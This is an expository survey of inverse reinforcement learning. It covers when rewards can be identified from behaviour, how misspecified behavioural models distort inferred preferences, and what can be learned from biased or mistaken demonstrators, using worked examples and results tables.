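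Restricting the reward to states made AIRL worse at imitation. On the Half-Cheetah running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811. An unrestricted reward is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to copy the expert, and Fu and colleagues used one in their main imitation tests. A later maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues gives a reason not to rely on AIRL for the reward either, since new policies trained on its state-only reward failed even in the original maze. The restriction removes one source of ambiguity, but the reward can still be wrong in places the expert never visited.

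### Watching the same person in different environments

The obvious way to find out why the woman goes left is to swap the rooms and watch her again. If she now goes right, she wants the prize. Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose the same reward produces a policy π₁ in one environment and π₂ in another. Both must satisfy the formula for r(s, a), so

α log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = α log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

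The policies and dynamics are known, so only v₁ and v₂ are unknown. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations for 20 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine v₁ and v₂, and hence the reward, up to a constant. Two environments are typically sufficient. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments do not differ enough if shaping the reward with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce identical rewards.

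The environments can differ in their dynamics or only in their discount factors. A patient person and an impatient one with the same tastes weigh the future differently, so comparing them can separate what they enjoy now from what they expect later. One person's behaviour can be enough if she faces a known deadline, because near the deadline she has little future to consider and her choices mostly reflect immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that such behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the analyst knows any final payoff, and the person's actions can lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

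Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test. The analyst writes the coefficients of v₁ and v₂ as a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states, or 19 in the example. But the analyst has to estimate the dynamics from data, and tiny errors can change the rank. Even when the matrix passes the test, two nearly identical environments will greatly magnify any errors in the estimated policies.

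All this assumes that the reward for an action is the same in both environments. That assumption fails if the reward depends on where the action leads. For example, if trains become less punctual, taking the train becomes less rewarding for a commuter who dislikes arriving late. The analyst can often fix this by treating lateness as a separate state with its own reward, but must first recognise that lateness matters.

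Rolland and colleagues also show that some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many environments the analyst observes. This happens whenever part of the state changes independently of both the person's actions and the rest of the state, as the weather does. A commuter may love sunshine, but she can't affect it, so her choice of train may not reveal that. This doesn't matter for an assistant that picks trains for her, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know how much happier she would be in a sunnier city.

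The door example also does not meet the condition for full identification. Watching the woman in both versions of the hall leaves two numbers undetermined, a reward for being in the hall and a reward for being in either room. She gets both whichever door she takes, so the learned reward still leads to the right door under either arrangement. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition under which a reward that fits two experts produces an optimal policy in a third environment, even if the reward itself is not identifiable. In a 2024 paper on the transferability of recovered rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied how far the aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment overlap with those that behaviour revealed in the old one.

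### Predictions that do not require the full reward

Economists faced this problem long before IRL existed. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a summary of their past behaviour can't reliably predict the effects of a new policy. Economists therefore often estimate preferences first, as in the study of the Danish car tax.

A classic example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987). Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. Rust used these decisions to estimate the cost of a replacement and how running costs rise with mileage. He could then compute how many engines Zurcher would replace at other prices.

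Zurcher's decisions alone fit many different combinations of costs. But Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues showed in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) that an economist can sometimes predict behaviour under new conditions without knowing the payoffs. The formula of Cao and colleagues shows why. Any two rewards that fit the same decisions differ by v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for some function v. Three changes have different effects on this difference:

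- *Engines become more expensive by a known amount.* The economist subtracts the same amount from the reward for replacing an engine in both versions. The difference between them is unchanged, so they still predict the same decisions. They also agree on how much worse off the price rise leaves Zurcher.
- *Engines wear out faster.* This changes the probabilities behind E[v(s′)], so two rewards that agreed before may now predict different decisions.
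- *The city pays a tenth of all running costs.* The economist has to scale the reward for keeping an engine but not the one for replacing it. The predictions may differ again, because the size of the subsidy depends on running costs that the decisions don't reveal.

Rolland and colleagues write that assessing the effect of a tax on financial transactions requires knowing investors' preferences for trading. This claim is too strong if the tax adds a known cost to each trade, in the same units as the reward, and leaves the market otherwise unchanged. If the tax also changes how prices move, they are right that a reward that only reproduces investors' behaviour is not enough.

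Copying behaviour and recovering the full reward are therefore two ends of a range, with many uses in between. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a way to measure how demanding each use is. The user defines a loss L(r, x) for making choice x when the true reward is r. For imitation, x is a policy and the loss is the difference between its return and the demonstrator's. For planning in a new environment, the loss is regret under the new dynamics. For learning the reward itself, x is a reward and the loss is its distance from the true one. If 𝓡 is the set of all rewards that fit the data, the user makes the choice with the smallest worst-case loss:

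min_x max_{r ∈ 𝓡} L(r, x)

The value of this expression shows how inadequate the data are for that use. Suppose the woman's behaviour shows that going left is worth 1 more to her than going right, but she may like the left door itself, the prize, or a bit of both. The same data then have very different worth for different uses:

| Use | Best choice | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a door with the original rooms | Left | 0 |
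| Choose a door after someone adds a payment worth 2 to the right door | Right | 0 |
| Choose a door after someone swaps the rooms | Toss a coin | 0.5 |
| State what fraction of her preference is due to the prize | Half | 0.5 |

Most algorithms pick one of the rewards that fit her behaviour. After the rooms are swapped, this can lose the full 1, and the user gets no warning. The cautious choice, tossing a coin, halves the possible loss, but it is better to watch her again with the rooms swapped.

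Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their method with a simulated person, Alice, who travels along a three-lane road and likes some of the objects on it more than others. They estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, for which the true value is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, including a demonstration and comparisons between routes, the rewards consistent with the feedback imply values from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.20, which has a worst-case error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback does not establish which policy Alice prefers, and a method that reported a single reward would have hidden this uncertainty.

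When the user wants a reward rather than a decision, the reward with the smallest worst-case loss may not fit the data at all. This is because it is a compromise between rewards that do fit, like the mean of a posterior.

### Errors that travel with the reward

When data are limited, a transferred reward contains estimation errors as well as ambiguity. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how these errors affect decisions in the new environment. To remove the ambiguity, they assume a value for the average reward of some reference behaviour in each state. For example, an analyst might set the reward for giving a patient no treatment to zero. Economists often make similar assumptions.

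This assumption can determine which reward is inferred. In the two-door example, if the analyst sets the rewards for the right door and for being in either room to zero, the left door must have a reward of 1. This reward function reproduces the original behaviour but fails when the rooms are swapped. Hao and colleagues say they study what happens after someone has chosen a normalisation, not whether the choice is correct.

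The usual approach first estimates the reward from the old environment and then plans with it in the new one, so any error in the fitted reward passes directly into the new plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, as a minimax problem in which one side proposes values and the other looks for violations of the equations. They prove that small errors in fitting the reward then have no direct first-order effect. Errors in the estimated dynamics of the old environment still matter.

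One comparison of the usual approach and the joint method used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, and varied the dynamics, the discount factor and the amount of randomness between environments. With 2,500 recorded episodes from the expert, the joint method cut the mean squared error in the estimated value of each state from 83.4 to 6.7, but reduced regret only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method had the same regret of 0.168 even though its squared error in the reward was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the usual approach. The joint method therefore predicts how well patients will do much more accurately, but barely improves the choice of treatment.

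### Choosing where to watch

A learner that can choose where to observe the expert can pick environments that reveal what earlier demonstrations left uncertain about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the first method of this kind with guarantees on how many demonstrations it needs. The learner has a fixed list of environments, such as a robot's workbench with objects of different weights, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the feature weights, it calculates how much the best policy in each environment would change if those weights changed. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where the policy is most sensitive to the combinations of weights it has learned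 little about.

After N demonstrations, the largest regret in any listed environment is at most of order

d⋆d_U/N

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the listed environments can reveal together, and d⋆ is a related number that also accounts for noise in the demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. For an environment not on the list, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that matter there but that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this term, so the choice of list matters as much as the choice within it.

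Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and a list of 10 environments. After 100 demonstrations they measured the largest regret over 1,000 new environments. In one set of tests the listed environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other some were much more alike than others. The figures are multiplied by 100:

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
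|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows count against the usual argument for IRL, that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. A reward learned in a single environment did worse in new ones than a copy of the expert's policy. Rewards had a clear advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments. In the uneven case, the learner also had to choose well among them. These problems are small, and the simulated experts followed the assumed maximal-causal-entropy model exactly, with a known amount of randomness.

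Another experiment used a list of 100 random mazes, each with three goals of different value. When the learner actively chose mazes from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in order. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these, which showed that no square it could reach was better than any other. This helped the learner work out what the expert wanted, though the same demonstrations would be useless for copying a skilled navigator.

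## What happens when the assumed link between preferences and behaviour is wrong?

A wrong behavioural model often does no harm to someone who wants to reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour in the same setting, but it can make the inferred preferences badly wrong. Skalse and Abate set out a framework that shows why. The demonstrator has a true reward R⋆, and some function g turns it into the policy she follows. The analyst does not know g, so the analyst assumes another function f, such as Boltzmann rationality with a certain β, and looks for a reward R_H that would produce the observed policy π under f:

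f(R_H) = g(R⋆) = π

The model is misspecified if f differs from g. The framework assumes unlimited data, so any error in R_H comes from the wrong model or from partial identifiability, not from a small sample.

### Why the error cancels for imitation

To imitate the demonstrator, the analyst applies f to R_H, which gives π by the equation above. The error cancels because the analyst has used the same wrong model twice, first backwards to find the reward and then forwards to find the policy.

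An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that changing trains has a 6.6-minute advantage for the commuter who does so on 84% of mornings. If the commuter actually acts by maximal causal entropy with α = 4, the true advantage is 4 minutes, and the analyst has mistaken the value she places on having two trains to choose from at the junction for a stronger dislike of the direct train. The analyst can still imitate her perfectly, because putting 6.6 minutes back into the Boltzmann rule gives 84% again.

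The inferred reward fails when someone uses it to choose for her. If the railway makes the direct train 5 minutes faster, it becomes the better choice by 1 minute, but an assistant using the inferred reward would still tell her to change trains. The same reward still predicts her behaviour well, because she would still change on about 60% of mornings. If the railway instead withdraws one of the two trains at the junction, the reward also fails to predict her behaviour. She would then change on 73% of mornings, while the analyst would still expect 84%.

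*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the term "behavioural misspecification" for a wrong assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour. The assumed model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward may differ from the agent's own.

The cancellation requires some reward to reproduce π under f, and a restricted class of rewards may not contain one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that under maximal causal entropy with a wrong discount factor, either no reward reproduces the expert's policy, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true reward. The first case can occur only when the class of rewards is restricted. If the reward can be any function of the state and action, setting it to the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities reproduces the policy,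 whatever the discount factor.

The imitator must also apply the same f as the analyst. Computing the best policy for R_H instead gives a policy that always changes trains, which the commuter does not do.

Researchers who study imitation often use "misspecification" for a different problem. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) uses it to mean that the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. For example, a driver may react to a sound that a robot without a microphone cannot detect. This mismatch does harm imitation, no matter how well the analyst understands the driver's preferences.

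### What each behavioural model tolerates

For learning preferences, Skalse and Abate ask when R_H is guaranteed to be equivalent to R⋆ even though f is wrong. They consider two standards of equivalence, the same best policies and the same policy ordering. Under either standard, a model f that works when it is correct tolerates a demonstrator g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R))

for some function t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the demonstrator has to behave as f would predict for a reward equivalent to her own. The results for the three standard models are:

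| Assumed model | Demonstrators for whom the best policies come out right | Demonstrators for whom the policy ordering comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational ones, with any β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Maximal-causal-entropy ones, with any α |
| Optimality | Only those who take every optimal action and no others | None |

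The Boltzmann model is the most tolerant because it treats the most frequent action as the best one. If the demonstrator does choose the best action most often, the exact frequencies don't matter for finding the best policy. But after the direct train speeds up, the commuter still changes trains on most mornings, although the direct train is now faster. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore wrongly concludes that changing trains is better for her.

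The optimality model tolerates no misspecification at all, and it doesn't determine the policy ordering even when it is correct.

A wrong noise level is harmless in the table because it only rescales the reward. Villin and colleagues give the same result for maximal causal entropy, where an expert who is twice as consistent as the learner assumes looks like one whose rewards are twice as large. They also find that the expert's resulting suboptimality grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small error in the assumed noise level has little effect.

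Rescaling does matter if the analyst adds known penalties to the inferred reward. If an analyst assumes α = 2 for the commuter instead of 4, changing trains appears to save her 2 minutes instead of 4, so it still looks better than the direct train. But if the direct train becomes 3 minutes faster, the analyst would conclude that she should take it, although changing is still better by 1 minute.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even if the learned reward only has to give the right best policies. The only exception is that the discount factor doesn't matter in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. This result requires the best policies to match exactly. Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that if the assumed values were nearly right, the learned reward's policy ordering would "presumably" be similar to the true one, but a year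 later they proved that this isn't guaranteed.

### Small mistakes with large effects

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate measure the error in the inferred reward by its STARC distance from the true reward. This distance is 0 if the two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate call a model ε-robust to a given demonstrator if this error never exceeds ε.

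One possible error is a small change in the observed policy. To be ε-robust to such changes, a behavioural model must give clearly different policies for any two rewards more than ε apart, because otherwise a small change could turn one policy into the other. No continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1, including Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy.

The problem comes from people who are nearly indifferent. With β = 1, someone whose rewards for coffee, tea and water are 0.02, 0.01 and 0 picks coffee 33.7% of the time and water 33.0%. If her rewards are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, these percentages swap. A change of less than one percentage point therefore reverses her inferred preferences. Excluding small rewards does not help, because adding 100 to the reward for every drink makes the rewards large without changing the choices.

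The theorem does not rule out guarantees for people with clearer preferences. Suppose the analyst knows that a Boltzmann-rational person's preferences are strong enough to affect her choices noticeably, but not so strong that she almost never takes a worse action. Then, in a given environment, a small enough change in her policy causes only a small change in the inferred preferences.

A slightly wrong discount factor can cause a large error even when preferences are strong. Suppose a woman can walk straight to her office, which gives her a reward of 1, or go through a café, which gives her 0 on each leg of the walk. She discounts with γ = 0.98, but the analyst assumes γ = 0.99. Her behaviour fits her true reward under either discount factor. Under the analyst's, it also fits a reward shaped with a potential of 1,000 at the café, which adds 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 to the reward for walking to the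 café and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for walking on to the office.

| Reward | Direct walk | Through the café, γ = 0.99 | Through the café, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | 1 | 990 − 990 = 0 | 990 − 980 = 10 |

The shaped reward does no harm to an imitator that keeps using a discount factor of 0.99, because it produces exactly the same behaviour as the true reward. But combined with the woman's real discount factor, it implies that she finds the café route ten times as good as the direct one, so an assistant that used both to plan for her would send her through the café every day.

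The leftover reward per visit is the error in the discount factor times the potential, here 0.01 × 1,000. A smaller error can therefore leave just as much reward if the potential is larger. Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discount factors, however close, the error in the inferred reward can be as large as 0.5, the STARC distance between rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) for the three drinks. The theorem covers every behavioural model that shaping doesn't affect, including all three standard ones, and every environment where actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate also note that studies of how people discount the future give a wide range of estimates, so an analyst is unlikely to know γ exactly.

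A potential of 100 is not extreme when the true rewards are around 1, though 1,000 would be. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100, so a state's value can be that large. Shaping the demonstrator's true reward by these values can produce a reward that only restates her choice probabilities. With a potential of 100, the leftover is 1 per visit, as large as the true rewards.

Assuming the wrong dynamics can cause the same kind of error, because reward can be redistributed over successor states without changing its expected value. Skalse and Abate's example is a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward could give 1 for each of these moves. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If moves to the left have the same rewards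 with the opposite sign, someone who knows that the floor is slippery will behave the same way under both. But an analyst who assumes that every step goes straight will conclude that the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

### Are the worst cases likely?

These theorems show that a wrong behavioural model can produce a bad reward, but not how often it will. They concern guarantees, and one bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore overstates Skalse and Abate's earlier work when it describes it as showing that a wrong model almost always produces incorrect rewards.

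A prior may exclude bad rewards such as the one containing 990 and −1,000, and Skalse and Abate make this precise. Suppose the true reward belongs to some class of likely rewards with probability 1 − δ, and the algorithm picks a reward from that class whenever one fits. If the behavioural model is ε-robust within the class, the inferred reward is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. In the extreme case where only one transition carries any reward, assuming the wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are best.

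Restricting the possible rewards to a class helps an analyst learn a person's preferences only if the class contains her true reward. The analyst therefore needs to know something about her preferences before observing her, and a mistaken restriction may exclude the right answer. For imitation, the class only needs to contain a reward that reproduces her behaviour.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and choose the values that make the observed actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how poorly the model's action probabilities approximate the person's real ones.

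Hong and colleagues first prove that if actions can take any value in a range, then for any assumed model and any recording, there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model in every state but whose reward is far from the inferred one. The recorded actions are also the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take. The construction changes the demonstrator's action probabilities only at the recorded actions. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. She follows the Boltzmann model unless θ is below 0.001, in which case she is a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the recorded one. The recorded choice is then strong evidence that θ is below 0.001, but the analyst cannot know this. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

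Their second theorem excludes these cases by assuming that both the real and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters change. The average error then satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ⋆‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π⋆, π̃)]

where θ̃ and θ⋆ are the inferred and true parameters, and π̃ and π⋆ are the assumed and real policies at the true parameters. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues give the intuition that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when the reward for chocolate rises. They found a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails, but argue that it holds for many natural biases.

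They also bound the KL divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause:

KL ≤ 2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ⋆| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ⋆))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With 4 actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the right-hand side is 400. A model that assumes the person acts completely at random never has a divergence above 1.4, so the bound says nothing about a case like the café example. It is informative only for much smaller mistakes or for people who don't look far ahead.

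Hong and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than this bound. In three small grids, the unknown parameter was the reward for reaching a goal. A nearer stopping point gave a reward of 1, and every move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who underestimated this chance or gave too little weight to the future, but inferred the reward as if the demonstrators made neither mistake. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the model, but less than proportionally. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander when the simulated pilot misjudged the engines or was still learning to fly.

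Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An analyst who assumed they were good pilots would infer the wrong location for the landing pad. The error in the inferred location shrank steadily as the analyst's model was moved from a near-optimal pilot towards the imitation policy. However, the imitation policy stood in for the people, so the test did not include errors in modelling the players themselves.

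Skalse and Abate raise three objections to Hong and colleagues' work. Hong and colleagues measure the error by Euclidean distance, which can be small even between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. They assume that only one reward fits the data best, although several usually do. They also don't establish when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations and warn that relying on their bound when its assumptions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inference.

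The two sets of results are compatible. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the analyst already knew the form of the reward and had to find only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Potential shaping would change that form, so an error like the one in the café example could not arise. When the analyst knows the reward's form, a roughly correct model of behaviour may be good enough to find a few unknown numbers in it. The tests provide little evidence about someone whose preferences could take almost any form.

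Other experiments show that the kind of mistake matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference using the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong model worsened the results much more than they varied between kinds of irrationality when the analyst modelled each correctly. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studied a demonstrator who is still learning which of several options is best. In a test with four options and 2,000 choices, the analyst was wrong about how uncertain the demonstrator had been at the start. The errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the demonstrator's experience outweighed her initial beliefs. In the café example, by contrast, more data from the same environment would not remove the ambiguity, because the wrong discount factor affects every observation.

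### When the analyst is wrong about the person's options

An analyst can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts, because it has flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot only copies her shopping, it will buy the packet she would have bought, but if it tries to buy what she wants, it will miss the cheaper packet that she might have preferred.

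Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person chose the best path among those open to her, and the robot inferred her reward while assuming a different set of paths. They generated 24 pairs of sets for each kind of mistake. The table gives the average regret, which here means the return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options:

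| Was the best path open to the person? | The robot's assumed set of paths | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some added | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing and some added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so a mistake usually made the robot's behaviour no worse. When the best path was open to the person, the mistakes also did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues explain part of this with a symmetry. If the person would choose the same path from either of two sets, mistaking the first for the second does exactly as much harm as the opposite mistake does good. The regret therefore averages to zero if both mistakes are equally likely.

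The last row includes one case with a regret of 24.7. The greatest harm occurs when the person's choice is the worst path in the robot's assumed set. In one example, a person had two paths, both long and crossing lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set left out her other path and included shorter paths with less lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted to walk a long way through lava, the opposite of the truth.

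These sets were random, so the averages don't show how common each mistake is among real people. Freedman and colleagues also tested one realistic bias, in which the person considered only paths that ended at the goal because she took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected that path, and its regret was 0.666.

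They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This makes the worst kind of mistake less likely, because that mistake can happen only when the person has options that the robot has left out. But it would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot already assumed too many options.

### When the expert and the learner face different dynamics

In imitation, errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour no longer cancel out when the learner's environment works differently from the expert's, as when a self-driving car learns from someone who drives a different model of car. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that uses maximum causal entropy to match how often the expert is in each state. It matches states rather than actions because the same action may have different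 effects in the two environments.

In their example, an expert can choose an action that usually leads to a good state, worth 1 per step from then on, or one that always leads to a bad state, worth −1 per step. Suppose the first action leads to the bad state 10% of the time for the expert, but never for the learner. The expert always chooses the first action, so it ends up in the bad state 10% of the time. The standard algorithm matches this frequency by choosing the second action 10% of the time. With γ = 0.99, this lowers its expected return by 19.8 from a possible 99.

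Viano and colleagues prove that the loss from such a mismatch is at most

γR_max d/(1 − γ)²

where d is the largest total difference between the two environments in the probabilities of the next state. In the example, d is 0.2 and the bound is 1,980. They call the bound tight, but it is 100 times the actual loss in their own example, which does grow in proportion to d.

The robust algorithm trains the learner against an imaginary opponent, which takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst possible move. With α = 0.9, the opponent accounts for the expert's 10% failure rate. The learner can then match the expert during training while always choosing the good state itself, so it can act without the opponent afterwards without any loss in performance.

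They tested this on five grids in which a random disturbance moved the expert up to 20% of the time and the learner up to 10%. The standard algorithm's performance fell as the mismatch grew, while the robust algorithm's performance stayed close to that of a learner that knew the true reward. The robust algorithm sometimes did slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise, because it was too cautious. It also needs a rough estimate of the mismatch to set α. If the opponent is too weak, performance falls as it does with the standard algorithm, and if it is too strong, performance falls slightly.

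Viano and colleagues scored the learned policies by the true reward but did not test whether the inferred reward matched it. Their experiments are evidence that a learner can perform well despite wrong dynamics, but not that it can recover what the expert wants.

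## What can be learned from a demonstrator who makes mistakes?

Suppose a colleague offers a woman crisps every afternoon. She would rather not eat them, but she takes them 73% of the time. A program that copies her also takes them 73% of the time, so its imitation error is zero. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers from the log-odds, log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, that she prefers eating the crisps by about 1 unit. This inferred reward has the wrong sign, which with only two options puts it at the maximum STARC distance of 1 from the true reward. Another year of observing the same behaviour would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

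Random slips would not have this effect, because the Boltzmann model correctly identifies the best action for anyone who chooses that action most often. But this woman makes the same mistake on most afternoons. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

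### Building the mistake into the model

Evans and colleagues replace the standard behavioural model with one that allows for false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward delayed by d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how short-sighted the person is.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain why the woman takes the crisps. Suppose they give her 3 units of pleasure immediately and 4 units of discomfort an hour later, when she feels ill, for a total value of −1. With k = 1 and delays in hours, she values them at 3 − 4/2 = 1 when her colleague holds out the bag. If her choices are otherwise Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes them 73% of the time. But if she has to choose five hours ahead, the value is 3/6 − 4/7 = −0.07, and she takes them only 48% of the time. A constant discount factor could not produce this reversal, because five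 more hours would multiply the pleasure and the discomfort by the same number. Choices made in advance can therefore reveal that she is short-sighted.

Evans and colleagues tested their model on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one episode, Alice sets off by the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. She is "naive", because she doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation. In another episode, Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She is "sophisticated", because she foresees that she would give in if she passed it.

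The program computes the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, short-sightedness and random error, given the observed route. For Alice, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. If the analyst is unsure what she knew, other explanations are possible, such as her not knowing that the closer branch was open.

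Evans and colleagues then compared these inferences with human judgements. They told 120 people that the traveller knew the area and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. This group gave its highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people saw a single trip without this background and wrote their own explanations. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest in their answers and in the model's results, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both.

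In the last experiment, the traveller chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking a detour to reach it. The model gave a 59% probability that the traveller preferred the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people, 54% judged that the traveller preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so this result is also consistent with an even split. The experiments show that the model's inferences in such cases are somewhat like people's, but they can't show whether either are correct. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

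### Opposite preferences behind the same behaviour

An analyst who builds in a bias has to know which one to build in. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They treat a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward and p is a *planner*, the rule that turns her reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward whatsoever, some planner connects the two. The woman's 73% fits all of these:

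| Planner | Reward for eating the crisps |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 1 |
| Anti-rational: Boltzmann with β = −1, so worse actions are likelier | −1 |
| Indifferent: takes them 73% of the time whatever the reward | 0 |
| Short-sighted, k = 1 | 3 now and −4 an hour later |

Choices made in advance can show whether the planner is short-sighted or Boltzmann-rational, but no choice can distinguish an explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and is equally bad at getting it. This ambiguity is worse than those that arise with rational demonstrators, because watching the person in more environments may not reduce it. Without assumptions about the planner, a machine that tries to serve the person also can't rule out large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the machine does,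 its regret under some possible reward is at least half the maximum possible regret.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior isn't enough to identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any pair that explains a policy can generate it by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent pair is almost as simple as the policy, because its planner is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward, and its reward is zero everywhere. A pair whose reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else is also almost as simple, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes only a few more symbols, so simplicity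 can't distinguish a sensible reward from its negative.

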